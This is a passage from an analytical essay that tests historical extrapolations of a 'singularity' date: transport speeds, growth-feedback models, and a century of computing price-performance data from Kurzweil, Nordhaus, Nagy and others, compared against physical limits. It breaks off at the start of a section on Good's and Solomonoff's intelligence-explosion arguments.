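Infinitely many vehicles then arrive within d/(1 − q) years. After n arrivals, the top speed has grown by a factor of R^n and the time left has shrunk by a factor of q^n. Speed at the arrival dates is therefore proportional to 1/(t* − t)^m, a hyperbola with m = ln R / ln(1/q). If the waits stay equal (q = 1), the same model gives an exponential.

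The waits can also keep getting shorter forever without producing a singularity date. If they last d, d/2, d/3, d/4 years and so on, their total is infinite, so speed grows superexponentially but is finite at every date. A singularity requires the waits to shrink faster than this, for example by a constant percentage each time.

The history of transport has very few waits from which to estimate that percentage. The aeroplane (1903) came 73 years after the railway (1830), and the German V-2 rocket (1942) came 39 years after the aeroplane. If the waits had kept shrinking in the same ratio, the next type of vehicle would have appeared in about 1963 and the singularity would have fallen in about 1987, close to Stine's date. Dating the rocket from Sputnik in 1957 instead makes the second wait 54 years and moves the singularity to about 2110, more than a century later.

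Stine saw that his forecast depended on a new invention. He admitted he had no idea how anyone would achieve near-infinite speed, and said that a trend curve "doesn't tell you how it is going to happen". He still concluded that a major breakthrough must be coming, probably within a few years, because the curve required one. But past inventions had produced the curve, so extending it assumes that inventions will continue on schedule and can't be evidence that they will.

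The existing technology could not have filled the gap. The best chemical fuels give an exhaust speed of about 10,000 mph, and the ratio of a rocket's fuelled mass to its empty mass rises exponentially with the speed it must gain. To gain 100,000 mph, a chemical rocket would need about 20,000 tonnes of propellant for every tonne it delivered, even if its tanks and engines weighed nothing.

American teams worked on possible successors, designing a spacecraft driven by nuclear explosions and testing nuclear reactors as rocket engines on the ground. The government ended the first project in 1965 and the second in 1973. Neither would have come near infinite speed, but their cancellation shows that politics and money can keep a new type of vehicle from being built, for reasons unrelated to past speeds.

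### Progress that feeds on itself

By the mid-1960s this kind of work had a name and official backing, but little agreed theory. Isenson (1966), writing in *Technological Forecasting in Perspective* from the office of the US Secretary of Defense, reported that people in government and industry increasingly used the term "technological forecasting" but did not agree on what it meant or how useful it could be. A curve like Stine's needed an explanation of why progress should make further progress faster.

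Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, traces the idea back to the French philosopher François Meyer, who proposed a law of evolutionary acceleration in 1947. For human history, Meyer relied on just four dates at which he thought development had turned upward: 4500 BCE, 550 BCE, 1100 CE and 1750 CE. The gaps are about 3,950, 1,650 and 650 years, each roughly 40 percent of the one before. In the model above, these shrinking gaps would converge on a singularity in about 2180. Four dates chosen in hindsight are weak evidence, and Roodman calls Meyer's explanation, which borrowed from Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, pseudoscientific.

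In *The dynamics of long-term growth*, Meyer and Vallee (1975) applied self-acceleration to technology. Vallee also extrapolated the growth of computer networks to what he called an "information singularity", which Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Socio-technological Singularity* describes as the point at which all existing information becomes available everywhere at once.

Economists of the period had more definite mechanisms. In Roodman's account, Simon Kuznets argued in 1960 that a larger population contains more geniuses, whose discoveries can benefit everyone. Kenneth Arrow proposed in 1962 that workers become more productive as investment accumulates, because they learn by doing. A simple equation shows what such feedback has to achieve before it produces a date. Let K be the stock of knowledge and N the number of researchers, and suppose each researcher adds to knowledge in proportion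 to what is already known:

dK/dt = aNK

If the number of researchers, N, is constant, knowledge, K, grows exponentially. If N grows exponentially and independently of K, the percentage growth rate of knowledge, aN, also grows exponentially, so K is a double exponential, which does not reach infinity in finite time. The curve becomes a hyperbola only if N rises with K. If N is proportional to K, for instance, dK/dt is a multiple of K². Kremer's population model has this feedback, because better technology feeds more people.

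Feedback between population and technology doesn't guarantee that a model reaches infinity at a finite date. Roodman describes a 1988 model by Ronald Lee in which population and technology each affect the other's growth, but their growth rates depend on the logarithms of the two quantities instead of the quantities themselves. This weakens the feedback enough that the solution is a double exponential.

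There is still a good theoretical argument for the hyperbola. Roodman points out that standard growth models produce steady exponential growth only when the modeller assumes that some factor, such as population or technology, grows at a fixed rate set outside the model. If everything in the model depends on everything else, steady growth almost never occurs. Sandberg reviewed singularity models and reached a compatible conclusion, that even small increasing returns tend to produce radical growth. A forecaster who assumes a constant growth rate therefore also needs to justify that assumption.

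For vehicle speeds, however, the feedback loop was never strong. A faster aeroplane does little to help an engineer design a rocket. Progress depended much more on research money, materials and military demand, which do not automatically follow from a new speed record.

### Lags that fall to zero

Some of the dates came from plotting a delay instead of a level. Principia Cybernetica Web describes a chart by Peter Peeters that shows how long it took before each of about a dozen fundamental discoveries was put to practical use. The lags fall along a straight line that reaches zero in 2000. Stine similarly wrote that the time from theory to working device was getting shorter.

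If a lag falls in a straight line to zero at time t*, it is proportional to t* − t. The speed of application, which is one divided by the lag, is then proportional to 1/(t* − t), a hyperbola. Extrapolating any lag linearly to zero therefore yields a finite-time singularity, even if nothing about the process suggests feedback. If the lag instead halves every decade, its inverse grows exponentially and never reaches infinity. With a dozen points, an analyst can hardly tell these two patterns apart.

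The lag did not reach zero in 2000. Regulators approved the first treatment based on CRISPR in 2023, 11 years after biologists demonstrated gene editing with the system. Vallee's information singularity came closer to happening, since a phone can now retrieve much of the world's published information in about a second. But light needs about 0.07 seconds to travel halfway around the Earth, so the delay cannot fall to zero and its inverse cannot grow to infinity.

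Principia Cybernetica Web warns against taking such dates literally, because an analyst may find different dates, or none, depending on the variable and the range of data. It still recommends the method for spotting possible crisis points, and credits Peeters with some success in "predicting" the First World War and the recessions of 1930 and 1974, although all three had already happened and the Second World War did not fit his model.

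### Price and the supply of scientists

Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science at Yale, focused instead on the number of researchers. In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963) he argued that science had grown exponentially for about three centuries and could not keep doing so for much longer.

If the number of scientists doubles every 15 years and a career lasts 45, three doublings fit within a career, and seven-eighths of all the scientists who have ever lived are still working. Price pointed out that this would have been true at any time during the exponential growth, although people liked to quote it as a sign of how exceptional the present was. The present was special because the growth was approaching a limit. Scientists were multiplying much faster than the population, and another hundredfold increase would leave more scientists than people. Price therefore expected the growth to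 follow an S-shaped curve.

His measurements are also evidence against hyperbolic growth in the past. Hanson (1998), in an early version of *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, cites them to show that the number of scientific journals doubled about every 30 years between 1650 and 1750 and about every 15 years after that. Science sped up once and then grew at a constant rate for two centuries. A piecewise exponential fits this pattern well, whereas under hyperbolic growth the doubling time would have kept shrinking.

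Other forecasters assumed that the supply of scientists would keep growing. According to *The Future of Scientific and Technological Publications*, Olaf Helmer of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the US military, forecast in 1967 that the number of scientists and engineers worldwide would increase from 5 million to 25 million by 2000 and that their combined output would rise tenfold. His forecast implies that their number would double every 14 years, close to Price's historical rate. UNESCO counted only about nine million full-time researchers in 2018, though the comparison is rough because that category is narrower than Helmer's.

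Prospect's *Ever accelerating hype* reports one analyst's suggestion that the world spent about as much on research and development in 1990 alone as it had from 1945 to 1975, while American patenting had stayed level since the 1970s. This is weak evidence of a slowdown in invention, because patent law and business habits also affect the number of patents. American patent grants more than tripled between the mid-1990s and 2019.

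Price was right that the number of researchers cannot grow faster than the population forever, but he expected the slowdown too early. The number of scientific papers has continued to grow by about 4 or 5 percent a year, doubling about every 15 years. As with Pearl's population ceilings, knowing that growth had to follow an S-curve was not enough to predict when it would slow.

Principia Cybernetica Web replies to such arguments that information and innovation are not material, so they don't run out as finite resources do. That may be true of ideas, but Price's limit applies to the people who produce them. In the equation dK/dt = aNK, knowledge can still grow without bound once N stops growing, but only exponentially.

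### Lienhard: constant rates and faster newcomers

Lienhard (1979), in *The Rate of Technological Improvement before and after the 1830s*, measured the rate of improvement within each technology, which studies of envelope curves had not examined. He collected 14 series and fitted an exponential to each. He excluded records that reflect only size, such as tall buildings and long ships, and kept measures that engineers had clearly tried to improve. He stated each rate as the improvement over 30 years, roughly an engineer's working life. The table shows eight of his series, with doubling times calculated from his rates.

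| Technology and measure | Period | Improvement in 30 years | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical clocks, accuracy | 1400–1920 | 2-fold | 31 years |
| Steam power, thermal efficiency | 1742–1850 | 2.5-fold | 23 years |
| Land transport, speed | 1803–1965 | 1.9-fold | 34 years |
| Refrigeration, coldness | 1860–1936 | 21.5-fold | 7 years |
| Air transport, speed | 1884–1967 | 10-fold | 9 years |
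| Liquid-fuelled rockets, height | 1926–1957 | 807-fold | 3 years |
| Particle accelerators, energy | 1930–1960 | 100,000-fold | 1.8 years |
| Computers, bits per addition time | 1945–1970 | 10¹²-fold | 9 months |

Lienhard concluded that a technology keeps improving at its initial rate until engineers reach a physical limit or replace it. Land vehicles kept improving at their old, slow rate after aircraft overtook them around the First World War. The combined speed record bends upward at that point, although neither kind of vehicle began improving faster. Much of what Stine took for self-acceleration is therefore a piecewise exponential, in which each new technology improves faster than the one before it.

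Hanson reports a similar result for world output in an early paper. A sum of four exponentials differed from the historical estimates by 1.8 percent on average, while the best hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004, differed by 10 percent. Some of the gap is due to the extra constants in the sum of exponentials.

Lienhard did find acceleration from one technology to the next. Technologies that began before about 1832 took around 40 years to improve by a factor of e, about 2.7. For later ones, that time shrank exponentially with the date of their invention, by a factor of e every 36 years. He argued that engineers who saw technology improving quickly came to demand still faster improvement, and he linked the change to the rise of professional engineers and industrial research laboratories.

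This acceleration does not make progress infinite at any date. The time needed for a given improvement keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. Even an envelope that always switched to the newest technology would be a double exponential. The forecasts still soon become extreme. By Lienhard's reckoning, a device invented in 1979 should improve about five-million-fold every decade.

His formula has not held up well since. For a technology that began in 2005, it implies an improvement of about 20-fold a year. The DNA sequencing machines that came onto the market around that time were among the fastest-improving technologies of their day, but they cut the cost of sequencing a human genome by a factor of only roughly 5.5 a year, from about $7 million in late 2007 to under $8,000 four years later.

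Growth rates within a single technology have not stayed constant either. At the rate in the table, particle accelerators would have reached energies of about 6 × 10¹⁸ electronvolts by 2010. Protons in the Large Hadron Collider, the most powerful accelerator ever built, reached 3.5 × 10¹² electronvolts that year. Colliding two such beams head-on is equivalent to hitting a stationary target with a single beam of about 3 × 10¹⁶ electronvolts, which is still about 200 times below the projection.

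The original data also had weaknesses. Only four of the 14 technologies began before 1832, and the records for the fastest-improving ones covered a few decades or less, too short a period to show whether progress would slow. The results also depended on the choice of measure. The height a rocket reaches rises roughly with the square of its speed, so the 807-fold improvement in height corresponds to about a 28-fold improvement in speed. Rockets would have stood out much less if Lienhard had measured them by speed, as he did aircraft.

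## A century of computing hardware

Computers improved faster than anything else in Lienhard's study, and they soon became the standard example for people who believe technical progress accelerates. In *What Next?*, his Turing Award lecture, Microsoft researcher Jim Gray (1999) divided a century of computing into three growth curves. Performance per price doubled every seven years between 1890 and 1960, in the age of mechanical calculators and vacuum tubes. It doubled every 2.3 years between 1955 and 1985, when engineers built computers from separate electronic parts, and every year after 1985, when they could fit a whole processor on one chip.

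A hyperbola, a double exponential or three ordinary exponentials in a row could all produce these falling doubling times. Gray did not choose among them or name a date. He noted that some people expected the acceleration to continue and others thought it might soon stop.

Gray's last doubling time may also overstate how fast hardware improved. He attributes the yearly doubling since 1985 to hardware that improved by 60 percent a year and software that improved by 40 percent. At 60 percent a year, hardware alone doubles in about a year and a half. The half-year difference greatly affects extrapolations of the series.

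### Kurzweil's double exponential

In Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), a collection of short statements by scientists and writers, the inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil said that the price-performance of computing took three years to double at the start of the twentieth century, two years around 1950 and about one year by 2004. He attributed this acceleration to feedback, with people putting more resources into improving computing as it becomes more cost-effective.

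*The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*, puts the argument into equations. Let W be the stock of knowledge about building computers, V the computing power that a unit of money buys, and N the resources devoted to computing. Power is proportional to knowledge, and knowledge grows in proportion to both power and resources:

V = c₁W

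dW/dt = c₂NV

This is the knowledge equation from the previous section, with resources in place of researchers. Kurzweil assumes that N grows exponentially, independently of W, which makes W a double exponential.

The equations contain less feedback than the verbal argument. If cheaper computing attracts the resources, N should rise with W, and the curve could then be a hyperbola. Kurzweil considers hyperbolic equations but rejects them, partly because he finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy, and partly because he thinks the data match a double exponential.

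Nagy, Farmer and Gonzales (2011), in *The singularity as a phase transition*, object that this misreads the hyperbola, which only implies that the trend must give way to a different one before the date. Kurzweil's own curve has the same difficulty, in any case. He fitted this formula to twentieth-century machines:

log₁₀ S = 6.00 × (20.40/6.00)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00

S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys. The formula stays finite at every date, but in about 2090 it gives 10^50 calculations per second, roughly the most that quantum mechanics allows a kilogram of matter to perform.

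The formula gives doubling times of 4.1 years in 1900, 2.2 in 1950 and 1.2 in 2000, somewhat longer than the three, two and one that Kurzweil quotes. It also predicts that by about 2023, $1,000 would buy 10^16 calculations per second, his estimate of what it takes to reproduce the functions of a human brain.

### Nordhaus and the break at 1944

In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), the economist William Nordhaus looked for the acceleration in a larger collection of machines. He assembled prices and speeds for 253 devices, starting with arithmetic by hand. On his scale, a person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds has a computing power of about one. To place the abacus, he used a 1946 contest in Tokyo, in which a Japanese champion with an abacus took an average of 75 seconds to add 50 numbers and the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator took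 120. By this measure, a champion using an abacus is about four and a half times as fast as a person working by hand.

No single test suits both an adding machine and a modern computer, so Nordhaus linked a series of tests, from the time needed for one addition to the standard benchmark programs of the 2000s. Errors can accumulate along such a chain, so he checked it by having a personal computer do 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions. In this direct comparison, the computer was 4.7 × 10^11 times as powerful as a person. The chain gave 4.1 × 10^11, which is very close over such a range.

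The real cost of a computation fell about seven-trillion-fold between 1850 and 2006. Nordhaus searched for a single break in the trend and found that 1944 fit best, although the data could not clearly distinguish it from nearby years. He also fitted a line whose slope could change every ten years. The table gives his continuous growth rates and the doubling times they imply. The last column shows how far off a ten-year forecast would have been if it had extended the previous period's rate.

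| Period | Growth per year | Doubling time | Error of the ten-year forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | Over a century | |
| 1945–1955 | 45.1% | 1.5 years | 86-fold too low |
| 1955–1965 | 42.5% | 1.6 years | 1.3-fold too high |
| 1965–1975 | 36.3% | 1.9 years | 1.9-fold too high |
| 1975–1985 | 21.6% | 3.2 years | 4.3-fold too high |
| 1985–1995 | 74.3% | 0.9 years | 190-fold too low |
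| 1995–2006 | 60.8% | 1.1 years | 3.9-fold too high |

Progress sped up sharply twice, at 1945 and 1985, and slowed in each of the other decades. Only the two jumps are highly significant, and some of the slowdowns are within the margin of error. Nordhaus could not explain the slow period in the 1960s and 1970s.

His rates also show how Gray's three averages can look like steady acceleration even if growth never accelerated steadily. Averaging his rates over Gray's three periods gives doubling times of 7.0, 2.1 and 1.0 years, almost exactly what Gray reported. Gray's first period therefore combines half a century of near-stagnation with 15 years of very fast growth, and the second includes a slowdown.

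The early part of the record is poor. Nordhaus found 32 technologies from before 1940 but considered the price and performance data fairly reliable for only 12 of them, and estimates for a single early machine can differ by a factor of three. Growth over short periods is hard to measure even with good data. Two benchmarks he applied to the same 30 personal computers from 1998 and 1999 gave growth rates of 24 and 38 percent a year.

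### The test of six record series

Nagy and colleagues formally tested the claim of acceleration. They used long-run data that Koh and Magee had collected on storing, transmitting and processing information. There are six series, one for raw performance and one for performance per dollar in each task. The storage series run from punch cards to optical discs, and the processing series from mechanical calculators to supercomputers. Five of the six begin in the nineteenth century. Each series includes only machines that set a new record.

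Koh and Magee had fitted a straight line to the logarithm of each series, which assumes a constant growth rate. It also assumes that the errors are independent, so that a machine above the line in one year says nothing about the next machine. Nagy and colleagues found that both assumptions failed. They replaced the straight line with a more flexible curve:

y = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ)

Here y is performance, t is time, and α, β and λ are constants to be estimated. As λ approaches zero, the curve becomes the exponential e^(α+βt). Differentiating it gives

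dy/dt = βy^(1−λ)

so the growth exponent p is 1 − λ. A negative λ means that p is above 1, and the curve then reaches infinity at

t* = −(α + 1/λ)/β

The doubling time is ln 2 × (1 + λ(α + βt))/β, which changes by λ ln 2 each year, so on a hyperbola it falls linearly and reaches zero at the singularity.

They also allow the errors of neighbouring machines to be correlated. The correlation fades as e^(−gap/ρ), where the gap is the number of years between two machines and ρ is estimated from the data. Several records above the trend in the same decade may have a common cause, such as a new kind of component, so an analyst who counts them as independent evidence will be too confident in the test's result.

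Even with this allowance, λ was negative and statistically significant in all six series, so a constant growth rate did not fit any of them. But Nagy and colleagues considered the margins of error for the singularity dates "much too large to enable any meaningful timing".

The six rejections are also not fully independent, because a machine that sets a record for speed often sets one for speed per dollar too, and the same advances in electronics helped with all three tasks.

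Nagy and colleagues next compared the hyperbola with two other accelerating curves, a double exponential and a pair of exponentials joined at a break date. By the Bayesian information criterion, which penalizes extra constants, the two-piece exponential beat the hyperbola in five of the six series, all except raw transmission speed, despite having six constants to the hyperbola's five. The double exponential, also with five, scored worse than the hyperbola in four series. But the differences were too small to rank the three curves, and they said the double exponential might still predict best.

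They had little faith in the two-piece exponential for forecasting, despite its scores. They argued that if the trend changed once, a forecaster can't use the model to predict whether it will change again. The objection is fair, as the table of Nordhaus's rates shows. But the hyperbola, though it needs only one equation, relies on an equally strong assumption that growth will keep speeding up in the same way.

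### A hyperbola without feedback

An appendix to the 2011 paper derives the flexible curve from a model of invention in which computers do nothing to improve computers. Suppose that an innovation has many requirements, such as a purer material or a better way to etch it, and that engineers meet each one at a random time. The innovation arrives when they meet the last. For a large number of fairly independent requirements, statistical theory says that the probability of arrival by time t usually approaches one of three standard forms, which the appendix writes as

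F(t) = exp(−(1 + λ(α + βt))^(−1/λ))

The second assumption is that the cost of an innovation depends only on F, and that the costs of independent technologies add up. Up to a constant, the only cost with these properties is −log F. Performance per dollar is one divided by cost, which gives the fitted curve. If λ is negative, engineers are certain to have met every requirement by a final date, when cost falls to zero.

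The model is speculative. It shows how the curve might arise but not why λ should be negative, which is what produces a singularity. It is still useful because it implies that even a real hyperbola in hardware would not establish that better computers speed up the making of better computers.

### What records and break dates can hide

Nagy and colleagues used records because an analyst then needs to find only the best machines, not every machine ever sold. But no machine sets a record while progress is stalled, so a stall appears only as a gap between points, and a stall at the end of the series does not appear.

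Records also improve when people build more machines. Suppose performance typically deviates from the trend by a factor of three. The best of 100 machines will then be about 16 times better than an average one. If a dataset has one machine for each early period and 100 for each late one, its records will improve about 16 times more than the technology did. This effect is small next to a trillionfold improvement and could not explain the jump of the 1940s, but it could bend the curve upward slightly, which is enough to make an exponential look like a weak hyperbola.

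The choice of break date also affects the result. Splitting Nordhaus's rates for the electronic era (1945 to 2006) at 1975 gives an average growth rate 11 percentage points higher in the second part than in the first. Splitting them at 1985 gives a difference of 31 points. Nagy and colleagues had a computer search for the date, but they judged the improvement with an ordinary likelihood-ratio test, which is too lenient after such a search. The information criterion has the same weakness because it penalizes a searched date as just one more constant. A larger penalty would shrink or remove the two-piece exponential's small lead.

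### A date from three doubling times

Kurzweil's three doubling times show how sensitive a singularity date is. Assuming they were three years in 1900, two in 1950 and one in 2000, they lie on a straight line that reaches zero in 2050, so they fit a hyperbola exactly. The line's slope is −0.02 years per year, which makes p about 1.03, barely above the value of 1 for an exponential.

The next table changes the numbers slightly and refits the line each time by least squares.

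| Doubling times in 1900, 1950 and 2000 (years) | Line reaches zero |
|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1 | 2050 |
| 3.5, 2, 1 | 2037 |
| 2.5, 2, 1 | 2072 |
| 3, 2, 1.5 | 2094 |
| 4.1, 2.2, 1.2 | 2036 |

The fourth row replaces the one-year doubling time with a year and a half, the doubling time for Gray's hardware without the software, and this moves the date by 44 years. The last row uses doubling times from Kurzweil's formula, a double exponential that never reaches infinity. A straight line through three of those doubling times still gives a date only ten years away.

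If each of the original doubling times has a standard error of 0.3 years, the 95 percent range for the date is 2017 to 2124. With an error of 0.5 years, the range is 2003 to 2281. With an error of 0.75 years, the range has no upper limit, because the data are then consistent with a constant doubling time. Estimates for individual machines from the early twentieth century differ by a factor of three, so errors of this size are modest for that period.

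A hyperbolic extrapolation of Gray's numbers does even worse. With each one placed in the middle of its period, a line through the doubling times reaches zero in about 2000, the year after his lecture.

### Price-performance since 2000

Better data after 2000 make it possible to test the curves instead of refitting them. Both a hyperbola and a double exponential require doubling times to keep falling.

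Kurzweil's forecast for 2023 was far too high. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023), a blog post that defends the long-run acceleration, lists the prices and speeds of that year's chips. Its cheapest source of ordinary 32-bit arithmetic was a $270 AMD graphics card, which gave about 8 × 10^13 operations per second per $1,000, or 1/125 of the forecast. Adjusting for inflation since 2005 closes about a third of the gap. Counting less precise 8-bit arithmetic also narrows it. According to figures in the post's comments, a $1,600 Nvidia card gave about 4 × 10^14 such operations per second per $1,000, or 1/24 of the forecast.

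A plain exponential would have come closer. If we take the formula's value and growth rate in 2000 and hold the rate constant, the forecast for 2023 is 1.4 × 10^15. This is 17 times too high for the AMD card, compared with 125 times for the accelerating curve. Growth was slower than the constant rate predicted, so any acceleration would increase the error.

A commenter on the post, a former chip designer, timed successive hundredfold improvements in the cheapest available computing. The first took six years, from 1997 to 2003, the next took nine, and the one that ended with the AMD card took eleven. The doubling time therefore rose from 0.9 years to 1.4 and then to 1.7.

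Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, found even slower growth among graphics processors, the chips used to train most AI models. In 2022 it analysed 470 processors sold between 2006 and 2021 and estimated that price-performance doubled about every two and a half years. In 2024 it estimated that the price-performance of leading AI chips was improving by about 30 percent a year, a doubling time of 2.6 years. Nvidia's flagship gaming cards barely improved on this measure between late 2022 and early 2025, because the newer card did about 27 percent more calculations per second but had a 25 percent higher list price. Kurzweil's formula implies more than a fivefold gain over the same period. One product line is weak evidence, and the newer card also moves data to and from its memory much faster, which matters for AI.

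During a shortage, prices can be a poor measure of hardware progress. Another commenter on the 2023 post argued that Nvidia's prices were so far above manufacturing cost that normal competition would make its chips about ten times cheaper. The former chip designer replied, citing company accounts, that Nvidia earned an operating profit of $33 billion on $61 billion of revenue in the year to January 2024, so it could have roughly halved its prices without making a loss. AMD, which made the card with the best price-performance, earned only $0.4 billion on $23 billion and had almost no room to cut prices. In any case, removing excess profits would raise price-performance once and leave its growth rate unchanged.

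Rieber's *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* extended Koh and Magee's series for instructions per second per dollar with later machines and found that it continued as an exponential. Other hardware has slowed, however. The same survey reports that makers of DRAM, the main working memory of a computer, quadrupled chip capacity every three years for two decades. After 1998 capacity doubled every two years, and between 2006 and 2010 it doubled only once. Hard drive prices fell exponentially for about 30 years, until floods in Thailand destroyed factories in October 2011. Prices rose for a time and then stayed fairly flat, which no curve fitted to earlier prices could have predicted.

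Energy efficiency is the clearest case of a constant growth rate that later slowed. Jonathan Koomey reports in *Technology Review reported today on our computing efficiency trends analysis* that computations per kilowatt-hour had doubled about every year and a half since 1946. Growth was exponential through vacuum tubes, transistors and chips, with no sign of the acceleration Kurzweil saw in prices. Koomey and Samuel Naffziger, an engineer at AMD, later found that after 2000 the doubling time for computers running at full load lengthened to just over two and a half years. Epoch AI's 2024 figure for leading AI chips was an improvement of 40 percent a year, which doubles efficiency about every two years.

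### Forecasts tested on data they had not seen

In 2011 Nagy and colleagues said they were working on out-of-sample tests. The results appeared in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), by Nagy, Farmer, Quan Bui and Trancik. They gathered cost and production records for 62 technologies, including chemicals, energy equipment and computer hardware. For each year, they fitted six formulas to only the earlier data and compared the forecasts with later costs.

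The most accurate formula was Wright's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage every time cumulative production doubles. Moore's law, here meaning that cost falls exponentially with time, was a close second. The two are hard to tell apart because production of most of these technologies also grew exponentially, in which case Wright's law reduces to Moore's. None of the six formulas was a hyperbola in time, so the study did not directly test the curve that had done well in 2011. It did show that a constant rate of improvement is a reasonable baseline for judging a hyperbola.

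Farmer and François Lafond worked out how wrong such a baseline should expect to be, in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (2016). They treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. Each year cost falls by an average amount plus a random shock, and the shock has a permanent effect on all later years. In the simplest version, a forecaster who estimates the average from m years of data and looks τ years ahead faces an error with variance

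σ²(τ + τ²/m)

where σ is the size of a typical yearly shock. The first term comes from future shocks, and the second from not knowing the true average rate. With 20 years of data and shocks of 20 percent, the typical error is a factor of about 2.2 after ten years and 3.5 after twenty. Farmer and Lafond made about 6,000 such forecasts for 53 technologies, using only the data available at each starting date. When they allowed for some correlation between successive shocks, the errors were about as large as the theory implied.

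The random-walk model weakens the case for a smooth hyperbola. In the 2011 test, errors fade over time and performance returns to the fitted curve. In a random walk it need not return, so a series can drift above or below a straight line for decades by chance, and some drifts will look like acceleration.

The upheaval of the 1940s is too large for yearly shocks to explain. Even with shocks as large as 50 percent, the average growth rate after 1945 would exceed the earlier one by more than five standard errors. Within the electronic era, the result depends on which year is chosen as the break. With the same shocks, the 11-point rise in average growth after 1975 is less than one standard error. The 31-point rise after 1985 is a little over two, but this is weak evidence because that date was picked for its jump in growth.

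### The reply from the long view

Defenders of the accelerating curve accept that recent doubling times are two or three years but say that the period is too short to show the long-run trend. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* argues that each kind of hardware follows an S-shaped curve, and that recent studies cover only the flattening part for graphics processors. A new kind of hardware should then restore the long-run trend, as transistors did when they replaced vacuum tubes. The post adds an AMD card to Kurzweil's chart, finds that the trend still holds after 123 years, and puts the current doubling time at 0.93 years. It suggests that price-performance could improve about a thousandfold by 2030, whereas an exponential fitted to recent data gives only a tenfold improvement.

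The long-run acceleration is real, and no single exponential fits the whole record if it includes the years before 1945. But the chart is a poor way to check the latest point, because it covers more than 20 powers of ten, and a hundredfold error takes up less than a tenth of its height. The card looks close to the curve even though it is 125 times below Kurzweil's formula. The formula also gives an improvement of about 260-fold from 2023 to 2030, compared with the post's thousandfold, which the post describes as approximate and based on a fit done by eye.

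The post also claims that anyone who used an exponential to forecast ten years ahead at any time in the past century would have been consistently wrong, by a growing margin. Nordhaus's rates contradict this. A forecaster who extended the latest rate would have been far too low in 1945 and 1985 and too high in 1955, 1965, 1975 and 1995. Extending the growth of 1945–1955 for three decades would have overestimated price-performance in 1985 by a factor of about 33. Exponential forecasts did fail badly at the two jumps, but a smooth accelerating curve does not predict jumps either.

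The argument from S-curves, like Stine's speed curve, depends on a new kind of hardware arriving on schedule. Commenters on the post name several candidates, including optical computers and devices that store information in electron spin. One of these may well succeed, but the age of the trend gives no information about when it will be ready or how cheap it will be.

Lower-precision arithmetic partly restored the trend. AI developers found that they could use it without much loss, and chip designers built circuits for it. The Nvidia card in the post's comments does about 83 trillion operations a second at 32 bits and 661 trillion at 8 bits, an eightfold gain. But designers cannot keep halving the number of bits for long, because three more halvings would reduce each number from 8 bits to one.

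### Physical and economic ceilings

Moore's law in the strict sense concerns the number of components on a chip. Gordon Moore noticed in 1965 that this number was doubling every year, and in 1975 he lengthened the period to two years. Until the early 2000s, shrinking transistors also made them faster without making the chip hotter, because engineers lowered the voltage along with the size, so each square millimetre of chip used the same power. Then transistors became so small that current leaked through them even when they were switched off, and the voltage could not fall much further. Clock speeds, which had risen from about 5 million ticks a second in 1981 to 2 billion in 2000, levelled off at around 3.5 billion. Manufacturers put several processors on each chip instead, which helps only if programmers can divide the work between them.

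Transistors are nearing the limit set by the size of atoms. Neighbouring silicon atoms are about a quarter of a nanometre apart, and the thinnest parts of a leading transistor are roughly 20 or 30 atoms across. Each halving of area cuts the width by 30 percent, so about nine more halvings would bring those parts down to a single atom. Stacking transistors in layers avoids this limit, but a commenter on the 2023 post points out that extra layers do not make each transistor more efficient, so most of the transistors would have to stay off most of the time to avoid overheating.

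Energy efficiency also has a physical limit. Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10^−21 joules. The same commenter estimates that a practical machine would need over a hundred times the basic unit of thermal energy per bit, or about 4 × 10^−19 joules, to keep random thermal motion from corrupting the result. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, uses about 3.5 × 10^−13 joules for an 8-bit operation. If each operation erases a thousand bits, efficiency could still improve by a factor of about 850, which would take 20 years at 40 percent a year. The figure of a thousand bits is only an assumption, and designers could in principle escape the limit with reversible computing, which avoids erasing information but needs more steps and more space.

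An accelerating curve would reach a ceiling of this kind sooner than an exponential would. If price-performance could still rise a thousandfold, an exponential that doubles every two and a half years would reach the limit in 25 years, while growth under Kurzweil's formula would reach it in about eight.

Funding may limit progress in chips before physics does. Nagy and colleagues quote Jurvetson's 2004 observation that the cost of a chip factory was doubling every three years. At that rate, a factory that cost $3 billion in 2004 would have cost nearly $400 billion by 2025. Leading factories cost $20 billion to $30 billion, so this extrapolation also failed, to the industry's benefit. The cost has still risen about tenfold in two decades, and only three companies, TSMC, Samsung and Intel, now compete to make the most advanced processors. They can pay for each new generation only if customers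 buy enough chips, and AI developers have supplied much of that money in the past few years.

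## Solomonoff's "infinity point": computers that speed up their own design

Records of hardware prices can't show whether better computers caused later improvements, because several curves fit the records and even a true hyperbola could arise without feedback. Some computer scientists instead started with a feedback loop, in which computers do the research that improves computers, and derived from it a date when growth would become infinite.

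### Good's argument

The British mathematician I. J. Good described the loop in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

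Good's argument contains no equation and no date, and its premises alone don't imply an explosion. He also needed to know how much better each machine would be and how soon it would arrive. If each improvement is half the size of the one before, the total 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … never exceeds 2, so an endless line of better machines stays below a fixed ceiling. If every successor takes ten years to design and build, only ten appear in a century.

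### Solomonoff's equations

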